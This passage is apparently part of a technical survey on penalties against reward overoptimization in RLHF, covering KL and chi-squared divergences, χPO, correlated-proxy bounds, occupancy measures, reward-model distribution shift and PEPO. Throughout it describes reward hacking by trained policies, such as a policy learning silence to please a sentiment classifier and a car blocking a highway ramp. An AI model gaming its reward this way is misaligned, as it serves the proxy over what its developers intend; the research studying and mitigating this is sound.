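Later theoretical work leaves this gap open for KL. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-regularized learning with an imperfect reward model, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future research. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which rules out unlimited proxy reward for a class of heavy tails.

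### When the reference policy only imitates a trusted one

The penalty can also fail because of the reference policy. A language model imitates people imperfectly, so it gives some probability to things the people it learned from would never do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a capable policy can exploit this.

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and a model that imitates the person takes it one time in 1,000. The KL divergence from the person to the model is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. If an optimized policy is identical to the model, its KL divergence from the model is zero, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

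Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every program that could explain the person's behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. One such program copies the person until some event that has never happened before, and then maximizes reward. It fits the past data as well as a program that copies the person forever, so the data cannot rule it out. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the imitator gives it at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times as much weight as the program that always copies. An optimized policy can therefore wait for the event and then maximize reward, and its total KL divergence from the imitator will be at most 100 bits, or 69 nats, however long it continues.

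More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the KL penalty on such policies extremely slowly. The theorem shows that these policies exist for an imitator nobody could build, but not that training a real language model would find one.

### An experiment with a 10-nat and a 20-nat budget

To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open-weight language model, as both the reference policy and a simulated student. They trained a policy to write the teacher's side of a conversation with this student. After each student reply, the policy received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

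They first tried a fixed KL penalty but could not tune it. Either the penalty stopped constraining the policy once the policy found a high-reward strategy, or it was so strong that the policy never started to learn. They then designed the policy so that its total KL could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per episode.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it could not stay silent as reliably, but still used most of its budget moving towards silence. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

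Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats. If they are right, the policy was further from real human behaviour than from the model that imitates it.

The evidence comes from one artificial task with a crude reward and only six runs, after the researchers discarded another that had learned too little. The theorem's argument is that behavior is simple because it maximizes reward, and the researchers acknowledge that this is not why the silence was simple. But the experiment shows that a policy can incur a KL penalty once to enter an unusual pattern and then continue it with little further penalty.

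Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, which would give each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation of a trusted person's behaviour and would ask for help when the explanations differ. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given KL distance of this reference is also within that distance of the trusted person's policy. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the policy would sometimes have to wait for human help.

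### Does KL constrain wording more than plans?

One view of these results is that a KL penalty keeps a model's text natural but hardly constrains its plans. The arithmetic partly supports this. If a policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 1.5 times as likely as the reference policy would, the KL term for that answer is 81 nats, even if its meaning hasn't changed. If the policy instead always adopts a plan that the reference policy would choose once in 1,000 times, and then writes exactly as the reference policy would under that plan, the KL term is 6.9 nats.

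Ziegler and colleagues' sign error also fits this view, since their model's text stayed fluent while its content became what labelers were told to rate lowest. In the Mixtral experiment, most of the KL penalty for the policy's silence came in the first few replies.

The KL penalty applies to plans because KL over a whole trajectory includes every difference in behaviour. A policy that always follows a plan with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference policy has a KL of about 28 nats. If a plan requires unusual choices at many steps, each one adds to the KL. The protection is weakest when one unusual decision leads to a course of action that the reference policy would then continue, or when the policy follows the plan only occasionally. Following the one-in-a-trillion plan one time in ten gives a KL of only 2.4 nats.

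Reporting KL per token, as is usual, can hide such a decision, so Cohen and colleagues recommend looking at the total instead. Their larger budget of 20 nats averages only 0.08 nats per token over an episode, yet it was enough for silence to replace the teacher's answers. When they lengthened the episodes without increasing the budget, the average per token fell, but silence was at least as frequent.

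## Which measure of distance best matches the risk?

KL divergence gives little weight to a rare response that has become much more common, even if the reward model badly overrates it. The leading alternative, chi-squared divergence, gives such a response more weight and limits how much the reward model's average error can grow as the policy moves. In experiments with language models, a chi-squared penalty has made training much less sensitive to the choice of β but has barely improved the best result. In tasks with many steps, the choice of divergence has mattered less than whether the penalty compares individual actions or the situations they lead to.

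### What one response adds to each divergence

Suppose the reference policy gives a response with probability 0.001 and the optimized policy gives it with probability 0.5, so the density ratio is 500. The response adds 0.5 × ln 500, or about 3.1, to the KL divergence and 0.5 × 500, or 250, to the chi-squared divergence.

The usual KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses, and researchers call it reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses, and uses the logarithm of the inverse ratio. Rényi divergences have an adjustable order α. Writing *w* for the density ratio,

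$$D_{\alpha}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[w^{\alpha-1}\big]$$

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows. Best-of-n sampling makes no output more than n times as likely as before, so its Rényi divergence is at most ln n at every order.

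The table shows the total divergence when one response changes in probability and the others keep their relative proportions.

| Reference probability → policy probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared | Rényi, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 → 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.69 | 249 | 5.5 |
| 0.000001 → 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 → 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 | 1.0 | 0.69 |

When a one-in-a-million response rises to 1% of the output, reverse KL hardly changes, but the chi-squared divergence reaches 100. Forward KL is largest when the policy stops giving a common response.

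Forward KL does little to penalize unfamiliar responses. If half of a policy's output is a string that the reference policy would never produce, forward KL is only ln 2, or about 0.69, while the other three divergences are infinite. Forward KL is more useful for preserving variety. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that reverse KL can let a policy collapse onto a few high-reward patterns, and that work on training with checkable answers uses other divergences mainly for diversity and exploration. To counter overoptimization late in training, *ARMOR* mixes in samples from outside the current policy.

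### How the penalty changes the best policy

Reverse KL, forward KL and chi-squared are all f-divergences, meaning that each averages some convex function *f* of the density ratio over the reference policy's responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a general result that they credit to Wang, Jiang and colleagues' *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023). For a suitable *f*, the best policy under the penalty satisfies

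$$r(x,y) = \beta f'\!\big(w(x,y)\big) + c(x)$$

where *f′* is the derivative of *f* and *c(x)* depends only on the prompt. As in ordinary DPO, the term that depends only on the prompt cancels, so each suitable *f* gives its own version of the method, with *f′(w)* in place of ln *w*.

The derivative *f′* also determines how much the policy raises the probability of high-scoring outputs. With reverse KL, *f′* is ln *w* plus a constant, so the density ratio *w* grows exponentially with the score. With forward KL, *f′* is −1/*w*, so the ratio is β/(*c* − *r*), which rises steeply at the highest scores. With chi-squared, the ratio is zero below a threshold score and grows linearly above it.

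The difference is large in the earlier example, where one response in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1, and the good responses score 0.8. With a KL penalty, the best policy gives worthless responses about 1% of the time at β = 0.05 and half of the time at β = 0.023. With a chi-squared penalty, where β multiplies half the divergence, it gives them 1% of the time at β = 0.002 and half of the time at β = 0.00004. The β values are on different scales, so only the ratios can be compared. Going from 1% to half takes roughly a halving of β with KL and a fiftyfold reduction with chi-squared, so a developer who doesn't know the right β has much more room for error with chi-squared.

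### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues built this behaviour into a method they call χPO, which changes one function in the DPO loss. Write *w*₊ for the density ratio of the preferred response and *w*₋ for that of the rejected one. The loss for one comparison is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(w_+) - \beta\,\phi(w_-)\big), \qquad \phi(w) = w + \ln w$$

DPO uses φ(*w*) = ln *w*. The added *w* comes from a chi-squared penalty, and the difference between the two terms is also clipped to a fixed range.

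The logarithm stays because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, where the formula for recovering the reward from the policy fails. A KL term of any positive weight prevents this. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which extends DPO to data with numerical ratings, also keeps the KL term in its chi-squared variant.

If rewards lie between 0 and *R*, the density ratio under the mixed penalty is at most 1 + *R*/β, up to a constant factor. Under a KL penalty, it can reach about e^{R/β}. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 21 and 485 million.

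### Why chi-squared gives a guarantee and KL does not

Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. On the optimized policy's responses, the average error can grow roughly in proportion to ε√χ². The penalty subtracts β times the chi-squared divergence. Writing *d* for √χ², the error minus the penalty is at most

$$\varepsilon d - \beta d^2 \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

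however far the policy moves. A KL penalty has no such property, because the possible error can grow much faster than the KL divergence. For the optimal policies with Gaussian scores, the error bound grows as e^K while the penalty grows only as K.

The regret of χPO against any policy that the developer would like to match is then, up to constants,

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

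*C* is again the better policy's average density ratio over its own responses. The term βC is the performance lost by restricting the policy, and ε²/β is the performance lost by letting it exploit errors. Setting β to ε/√C makes the total proportional to ε√C. The guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the policy the developer wants to match. The comparable guarantee for DPO depends on the policy the data cover worst, among all those the model could represent, and for a language model that coverage is usually very poor.

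Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses. With 1,000 comparisons, their example has these numbers:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Rare and bad | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Worthless | 0.499 | 0 |

The comparisons have a 14% chance of including neither rare response, in which case the data cannot show which one is good. If the reward model then ranks them the wrong way round, at β = 0.032 DPO gives the rare bad response more than 99.9% of the time and χPO gives it 0.8% of the time. Raising β to 0.15 would cut DPO's figure to about 3%, so this example alone doesn't show that a well-tuned DPO would fail. The same paper also includes a harder problem in which no value of β works well for DPO.

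The guarantee assumes that the preference data come from the reference policy and that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be circular, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. The best β depends on *C*, which a developer usually doesn't know. A β chosen without it gives a weaker guarantee, proportional to *C* instead of √*C*.

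The χPO experiments used the Reddit summarization data and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged how often each policy's summaries beat a baseline. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
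| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At each method's best setting, the difference is smaller than the standard errors. χPO does better when β is too low or training goes on too long. It still overoptimized, however, and its win rate at β = 0.05 fell below 50% after four epochs. It also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did at the same β, so some of its robustness may come from moving less. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites the result as a reason to study the whole family of f-divergences, which still lacked a unified theory.

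### A guarantee based on correlation

χPO applies to preference data, but people also write reward functions by hand. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, cover both cases by defining what makes a proxy reasonable in the first place. If someone optimized the exact negative of the true reward, the outcome would be bad, but few people would call it reward hacking, because nobody would have considered that function a proxy. At the other extreme, earlier researchers had tried to define a proxy that nobody could hack, and found that only a rescaled copy of the true reward qualified.

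Laidlaw and colleagues require only a positive correlation *r* between proxy and true reward, measured over the situations and actions visited by the reference policy, which they call the base policy. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk about the paper, Laidlaw describes the base policy as the behaviour that the designers had in mind or that produced the reward model's training data. An accurate reward model meets the requirement. If its mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, *r* is at least 0.9.

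Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. Overoptimization can therefore erase most of a policy's early improvement in true reward without counting as reward hacking.

Let Δ be a policy's gain in average reward over the reference policy, and σ the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. The main theorem is

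$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

To prove this, we express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages and subtract *r* times the true reward from the proxy. Under the reference policy, the remainder has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − *r*². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − *r*²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from true reward.

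A developer can therefore maximize the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with

$$\lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

A correlation of 0.8 calls for a coefficient of 0.6σ, and a correlation of 0.95 for 0.31σ. With a perfect proxy the penalty disappears.

The bound is conservative. In the earlier Gaussian example, where noise accounts for 20% of the variance in the scores, *r* is about 0.89. At half a nat, the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.46 standard deviations of true reward, but the actual gain is 0.89. Beyond about 1.3 nats it guarantees no gain, although true reward keeps rising. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct problems in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. In such cases the penalty can still prevent reward hacking, but the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

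### Actions and the situations they lead to

A system that acts over many steps changes the situations it later faces. Its occupancy measure is the distribution of situations *s* and actions *a* that it visits over time:

$$\mu_{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big]$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The chi-squared divergence in the theorem compares occupancy measures. The usual RLHF penalty instead compares action distributions, measuring how differently the reference policy would act in each situation the optimized policy reaches.

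In one of the paper's environments, a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy decides how much insulin to give. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy can save money by giving slightly less insulin at each step, which keeps its action distributions close to those of the reference policy. But the shortfall accumulates, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range, at levels that the reference policy rarely reaches, so the two policies' occupancy measures are very different.

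Suppose a machine can break permanently, with a 1% chance per step under the reference policy and a 2% chance under the optimized policy. While the machine still works, the KL divergence between the action distributions is only 0.004 nats per step. After 70 steps, though, the chance that it still works is 49% under the reference policy and 24% under the optimized one. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar problem to prove that penalizing the average divergence between action distributions cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward, whichever f-divergence the penalty uses.

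The proof concerns an average over steps. The total KL over the 70 steps is 0.15 nats, slightly more than the 0.13 nats between the two policies' distributions of final outcomes. The total can't be smaller than the KL between final outcomes, because a full history distinguishes two policies at least as well as the final outcome does.

When a language model writes a single answer, comparing action distributions gives the same total KL as comparing occupancy measures, because the situation at each step is the text so far, which already contains the full history. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to diverge as developers train agents over several turns of conversation or with tools. Small changes in an agent's behaviour could then accumulate in a database or a set of files, as they do in the patient's blood.

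### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the glucose simulator and four other environments:

- In traffic control, a policy drives some of the cars near a highway on-ramp. The true reward is a short average commute and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, a car learned to stop on the ramp for good, which kept the highway fast and trapped everyone behind it.
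- In pandemic mitigation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In RLHF, the proxy is a 70-million-parameter reward model, an 8-billion-parameter reward model serves as the truth, and the policy is a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered.

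The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds with the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose results are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
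| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In glucose control, neither the KL nor the chi-squared penalty on actions improved on the reference policy. Both penalties on occupancy measures closed most of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, and they performed similarly. In the grid world, chi-squared was clearly better than KL, but only when applied to occupancy measures.

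The advantage isn't uniform. The researchers also tried penalties based only on the situations visited, ignoring the actions. In traffic control, the chi-squared version did worse (−2.18) than a penalty on actions. In pandemic mitigation, the KL version gave the best result of any penalty (−10.24), though it was still far from the result of training on the true reward.

In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 ± 0.07 and the KL penalty scored 16.81 ± 0.27 (± gives the standard deviation across seeds). The difference of 0.13 is half of KL's standard deviation and small compared with the nearly 8 points that either penalty preserves. Chi-squared's reliability is stronger evidence in its favor. It beat the reference policy at every coefficient tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. When GPT-4o mini compared the policies with the reference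 policy, the chi-squared runs won between 52.0% and 54.0% of the time. The KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8%, because one seed ended in reward hacking.

This reliability matters more in practice than the table shows, because the researchers chose each coefficient by checking the true reward, which a developer usually cannot do.

### What the alternatives cost

The density ratio that makes chi-squared sensitive to rare responses also makes it hard to estimate. For the optimal policy with Gaussian scores at 8 nats, estimating KL to within 10% takes about 25 sampled responses. Estimating chi-squared to the same precision takes nearly 900 million, because a few responses with enormous ratios dominate the average. At half a nat, the two need similar numbers of samples, about 430 for chi-squared and 400 for KL. Chi-squared is therefore practical as a penalty that keeps the policy close, but much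 less so for measuring how far a policy has already moved.

KL is also easier to estimate because it is a sum over tokens. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) explains that KL is usually intractable to compute exactly, but that estimates are provably tighter when they use the model's full next-token distribution instead of only the sampled token. This method doesn't carry over directly to chi-squared, which depends on the density ratio of the whole response, a product over tokens.

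Occupancy measures are also difficult to use because nobody can calculate them exactly in a realistic environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the density ratio between the policy and the reference policy by training a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish their situations and actions. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of this ratio. The training loop collects new behaviour from both policies, updates the discriminator, lowers the reward wherever the estimated ratio is high, and then updates the policy with PPO. The estimates were accurate in the glucose simulator, but the method needed safeguards against extreme values. When the researchers removed the limit on the discriminator's contribution to the reward, numerical errors stopped the training.

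A chi-squared penalty can also discourage harmless or useful changes. The greeting in the earlier example, which the reference policy would use once in 22,000 answers, adds 10 nats of KL but about 22,000 to the chi-squared divergence. If the reference policy solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, a policy that always solves it has a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. A policy that always produces an equally rare flaw gets the same penalty, so a developer who wants the model to learn something new must lower β and accept weaker protection against such flaws.

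Applying KL to occupancy measures doesn't remove the problem Kwa and colleagues found with heavy-tailed errors. Their first theorem covers distributions in general, so a policy that can occasionally reach extreme situations can still gain a lot of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

Chi-squared divergence reflects the change in the earlier heavy-tailed example, where the probability of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³. As the threshold rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls almost to zero, while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million. But this works only if the scores have finite variance. If the probability falls only as 1/*t*^1.5, the chi-squared divergence also shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, and only a Rényi divergence of order above 3 would keep growing.

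## Is the reference policy the distribution the reward model was trained on?

The reference policy often differs from the distribution the reward model was trained on. KL and chi-squared penalties usually measure how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, but a reward model's accuracy depends on the prompts and responses in its training data, and other models may have written those responses. The measured distance can then be zero even when the reward model is scoring text unlike its training data.

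### Four distributions

RLHF involves four distributions that are easy to confuse: the preference data, the held-out set, the reference policy, and the prompts given to the policy during RLHF or deployment. The held-out set is usually a random part of the preference data, but it can also be a public benchmark with prompts and responses from other sources. The prompts used in RLHF or deployment may differ from those in the preference data.

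Suppose the preference data came from older models, which gave short answers 98% of the time and long ones 2%. The new reference policy gives long answers 95% of the time. The reward model's score is off by 0.05 on short answers and by 0.5 on long ones, which it rarely saw in training. On held-out preference data, its average error is 0.06.

| Policy | Share of long answers | KL from the reference policy (nats) | Average error of the reward model |
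|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference policy | 95% | 0 | 0.48 |
| Even mix | 50% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Same as the preference data | 2% | 2.84 | 0.06 |

At zero KL, before any optimization, the reward model's error is already eight times the error measured in the held-out check. Moving towards short answers would make the scores more reliable, but it would add up to 2.84 nats of KL, which the penalty discourages. The penalty here therefore keeps the policy where the reward model is least accurate, though short answers aren't necessarily better and the developer may have good reasons to want long ones.

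### How the mismatch arises

Developers often train reward models on public preference data, where most of the responses come from other people's models. Malik and colleagues, for example, used two datasets to train reward models. One has 270,000 comparisons between responses from a wide pool of language models, and the other combines 80,000 comparisons from existing datasets.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested whether it matters which model writes the responses used to train a reward model. In each version of the experiment, GPT-4.1 labeled pairs of responses, a reward model was trained on the labels, and a policy was trained against that reward model. The responses came either from the policy's own starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, or from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model.

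| Source of the responses | Win rate judged by GPT-4.1 | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's starting model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

The stronger model's responses produced a worse reward model for this policy. Adding them to the policy's own responses raised the win rate but not the score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The paper attributes this to the reward model learning superficial features from the Gemini responses that appeal to an AI judge.

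Other developers skip the preference data and download a finished reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, used one from the Skywork series and tried it on several sets of prompts. The reward model separated preferred from rejected responses by a wider average margin on the existing responses in the HelpSteer3 dataset than on any other dataset tested. But when the policy wrote its own responses to the HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward model scored them inconsistently. The final run used prompts from a different dataset.

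New prompts can make a reward model less accurate even when the responses come from a familiar model. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues report that many become less accurate when the subject or difficulty of the questions changes, or when the format of the reasoning does.

### A bound that starts from the reward model's data

The generalization bound by Tang and colleagues allows for such changes. It limits the gap between the RLHF objective as a trainer measures it and its value under the true reward and an exact KL penalty. The gap consists of sampling error, reward shift and the effect of clipping the KL estimate.

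The limit on reward shift is the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound, with the distance starting from *D*_train, the distribution of prompts and responses that the reward model learned from:

$$\text{reward shift error} \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{L}, \qquad C = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi \,\|\, D_{\mathrm{train}})}$$

Here *D*_π is the distribution that the optimized policy produces on the RLHF prompts, and *L* is the reward model's mean squared error on *D*_train. In the example with short and long answers, the reference policy has a chi-squared divergence of 44 from the preference data, so *C* is 6.7. The root-mean-square error on those data is 0.086, which gives a bound of 0.58. The actual average error is 0.48, so the bound correctly indicates a risk of large error even though the KL divergence from the reference policy is zero.

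*C* is at most the product of the prompt and policy factors mentioned earlier:

$$C \le C_{\mathrm{prompt}} \cdot C_{\mathrm{policy}}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{prompt}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{\mathrm{label}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\mathrm{label}}(x)}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

Here ρ_label is the distribution of prompts in the preference data and ρ is the distribution of prompts in RLHF. Suppose coding questions make up 5% of the preference data and half of the RLHF prompts, with the mix otherwise unchanged. The prompt factor is then 2.3, even if the policy answers every question exactly as the models in the preference data did.

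The policy factor has the same form, but it uses the density ratio of responses to a given prompt and takes the value for the worst prompt. A large change on one prompt can therefore make the factor large while the average KL stays small. Tang and colleagues separate the two factors because they have different causes and remedies. For example, a tighter KL penalty doesn't address a change in prompts.

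However, they use the same symbol for the reference policy and for the mixture of models that wrote the preference data. A policy factor calculated from the usual reference policy equals 1 at the start of training, so it leaves out the mismatch in the example. The distance has to be measured from the distribution of the preference data, and developers often cannot calculate it because they don't have the probabilities from the models that wrote the responses. They also cannot observe *L* directly, because pairwise preferences don't reveal the true reward. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying sources of error than for predicting how much error they cause.

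### What clipping does to the KL estimate

A few extreme log density ratios can make the KL estimate unstable, so researchers often clip each log ratio to a range from −τ to τ. With τ = 10, a response that is 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy gets the same penalty as one that is 10 trillion times as likely.

Clipping reduces noise, because the bound on the sampling error is proportional to 1 + 2βτ. But it also introduces a bias of up to

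$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,\,0)\big]$$

where ℓ is the log ratio before clipping. Collecting more samples does not reduce this bias.

Tang and colleagues derive the threshold that minimizes the total bound. The share of responses it clips shrinks as the sample grows. At 95% confidence, with four responses per prompt, it clips about 14% of responses for 1,000 prompts and 1.4% for 100,000.

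This threshold is the best one for measuring the objective, but it may not be the best for limiting drift. The clipped responses are those whose probabilities have changed the most, and raising their probabilities further beyond the threshold doesn't increase their penalty.

### Preference optimization with an unknown data distribution

The guarantee for χPO, the chi-squared version of DPO, assumes that the preference data come from the reference policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption is often false. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, the responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

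Their method, PEPO, needs no such probabilities:

1. Split the comparisons into separate parts and train a DPO-style policy on each part. The policies share one frozen language model and differ only in small added components.
2. Put the policies' probabilities for each prompt on a common scale, and give each response the lowest value that any of them assigns to it.
3. Rescale the results to add up to one.

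Policies trained on separate comparisons should mostly agree about responses that are common in the data and disagree about rare ones. Taking the lowest value therefore penalizes poorly covered responses, even if no one knows how common they were.

Barla and colleagues prove that the regret against a better policy shrinks in proportion to √(*C*\*/*N*), where *N* is the number of comparisons. *C*\* is the better policy's average density ratio, as in the χPO guarantee, but relative to the preference data. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the data cover the better policy, not on how close that policy is to the reference policy. But the proof treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a finite table, and the bound grows with the number of entries. Text has so many possible entries that the bound guarantees nothing in practice. Barla and colleagues consider a proof for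 more general models the most important open problem.

They also tested the idea on a problem with three possible responses. The best response had an average true reward of 1.5, and the other two had 1. The best response made up 93% of the preference data, but the reference policy gave it 0.025% of the time and gave one of the worse responses 99.95% of the time. A policy that always gives the best response is 0.07 nats from the preference data and 8.3 nats from the reference policy.

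χPO failed on this problem. Because the best response was rare under the reference policy, χPO discounted its high estimated reward as unreliable, although the data contained plenty of evidence for it. DPO failed because the data contained few examples of the worse responses, so it could easily overrate one of them. PEPO found the best response when it had enough data. When the reference policy matched the preference data, both χPO and PEPO did better than DPO.

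PEPO also beat χPO on UltraFeedback. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO's responses won 76.1% of comparisons with the initial model's, against 70.7% for χPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the win rates were 87.2% and 82.8%. Each figure comes from the method's best epoch, and PEPO used a faster token-by-token approximation. Combining several policies might also help when the data do come from the reference policy, so these results don't isolate the effect of the mismatch. The three-response problem does, but it is much simpler than language.

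In these experiments, stopping DPO at its lowest loss on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons did not select the best available policy, and policies with higher losses often had better win rates.

### When do benchmark scores predict training results?

Malik and colleagues started all 17 of their PPO runs from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. The table shows four of the reward models. "Both" means the two preference datasets described earlier, which the researchers call Tulu and Skywork. The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so their values can't be compared.

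| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The Llama-based reward model had the highest benchmark score and was the best at choosing among 16 responses, but PPO against it barely improved the policy. It was trained on the same comparisons as the reward model in the first row, with the same learning rate and number of epochs, so the preference data cannot explain the difference. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct even share a pretrained ancestor, Llama 3.1 8B Base.

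The best-of-16 result shows that the Llama-based reward model could pick out good responses from the reference policy's own samples. Best-of-16 stays within 1.84 nats of the reference policy, while PPO can go much further, so the two reward models may differ mainly in how they score responses the reference policy rarely produces. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives. This bias could push a policy toward worse responses, but the experiments don't establish that it caused the poor PPO results.

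The researchers attribute the smaller drop in the Skywork row to mismatched prompts, because the PPO prompts came from the Tulu data. But the Tulu data also include responses written by Tulu 3 8B SFT itself, so the change in responses may have contributed.

Even when the reward model was matched to the policy, the benchmark could identify bad reward models but not rank the good ones. Nine of the matched models had benchmark scores ranging from 49.8 to 68.7, yet their results after PPO were all between 59.5 and 60.7. The three with much lower benchmark scores had results of 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 after PPO.

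Other studies have also found that reward models' benchmark scores only weakly predict how well the trained policy performs. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse RLHF results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results, and that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. In *R-Align* (2026), a Qwen3-8B policy was trained against each of two AI judges with similar benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily with both judges, but with one of them the policy's performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed.

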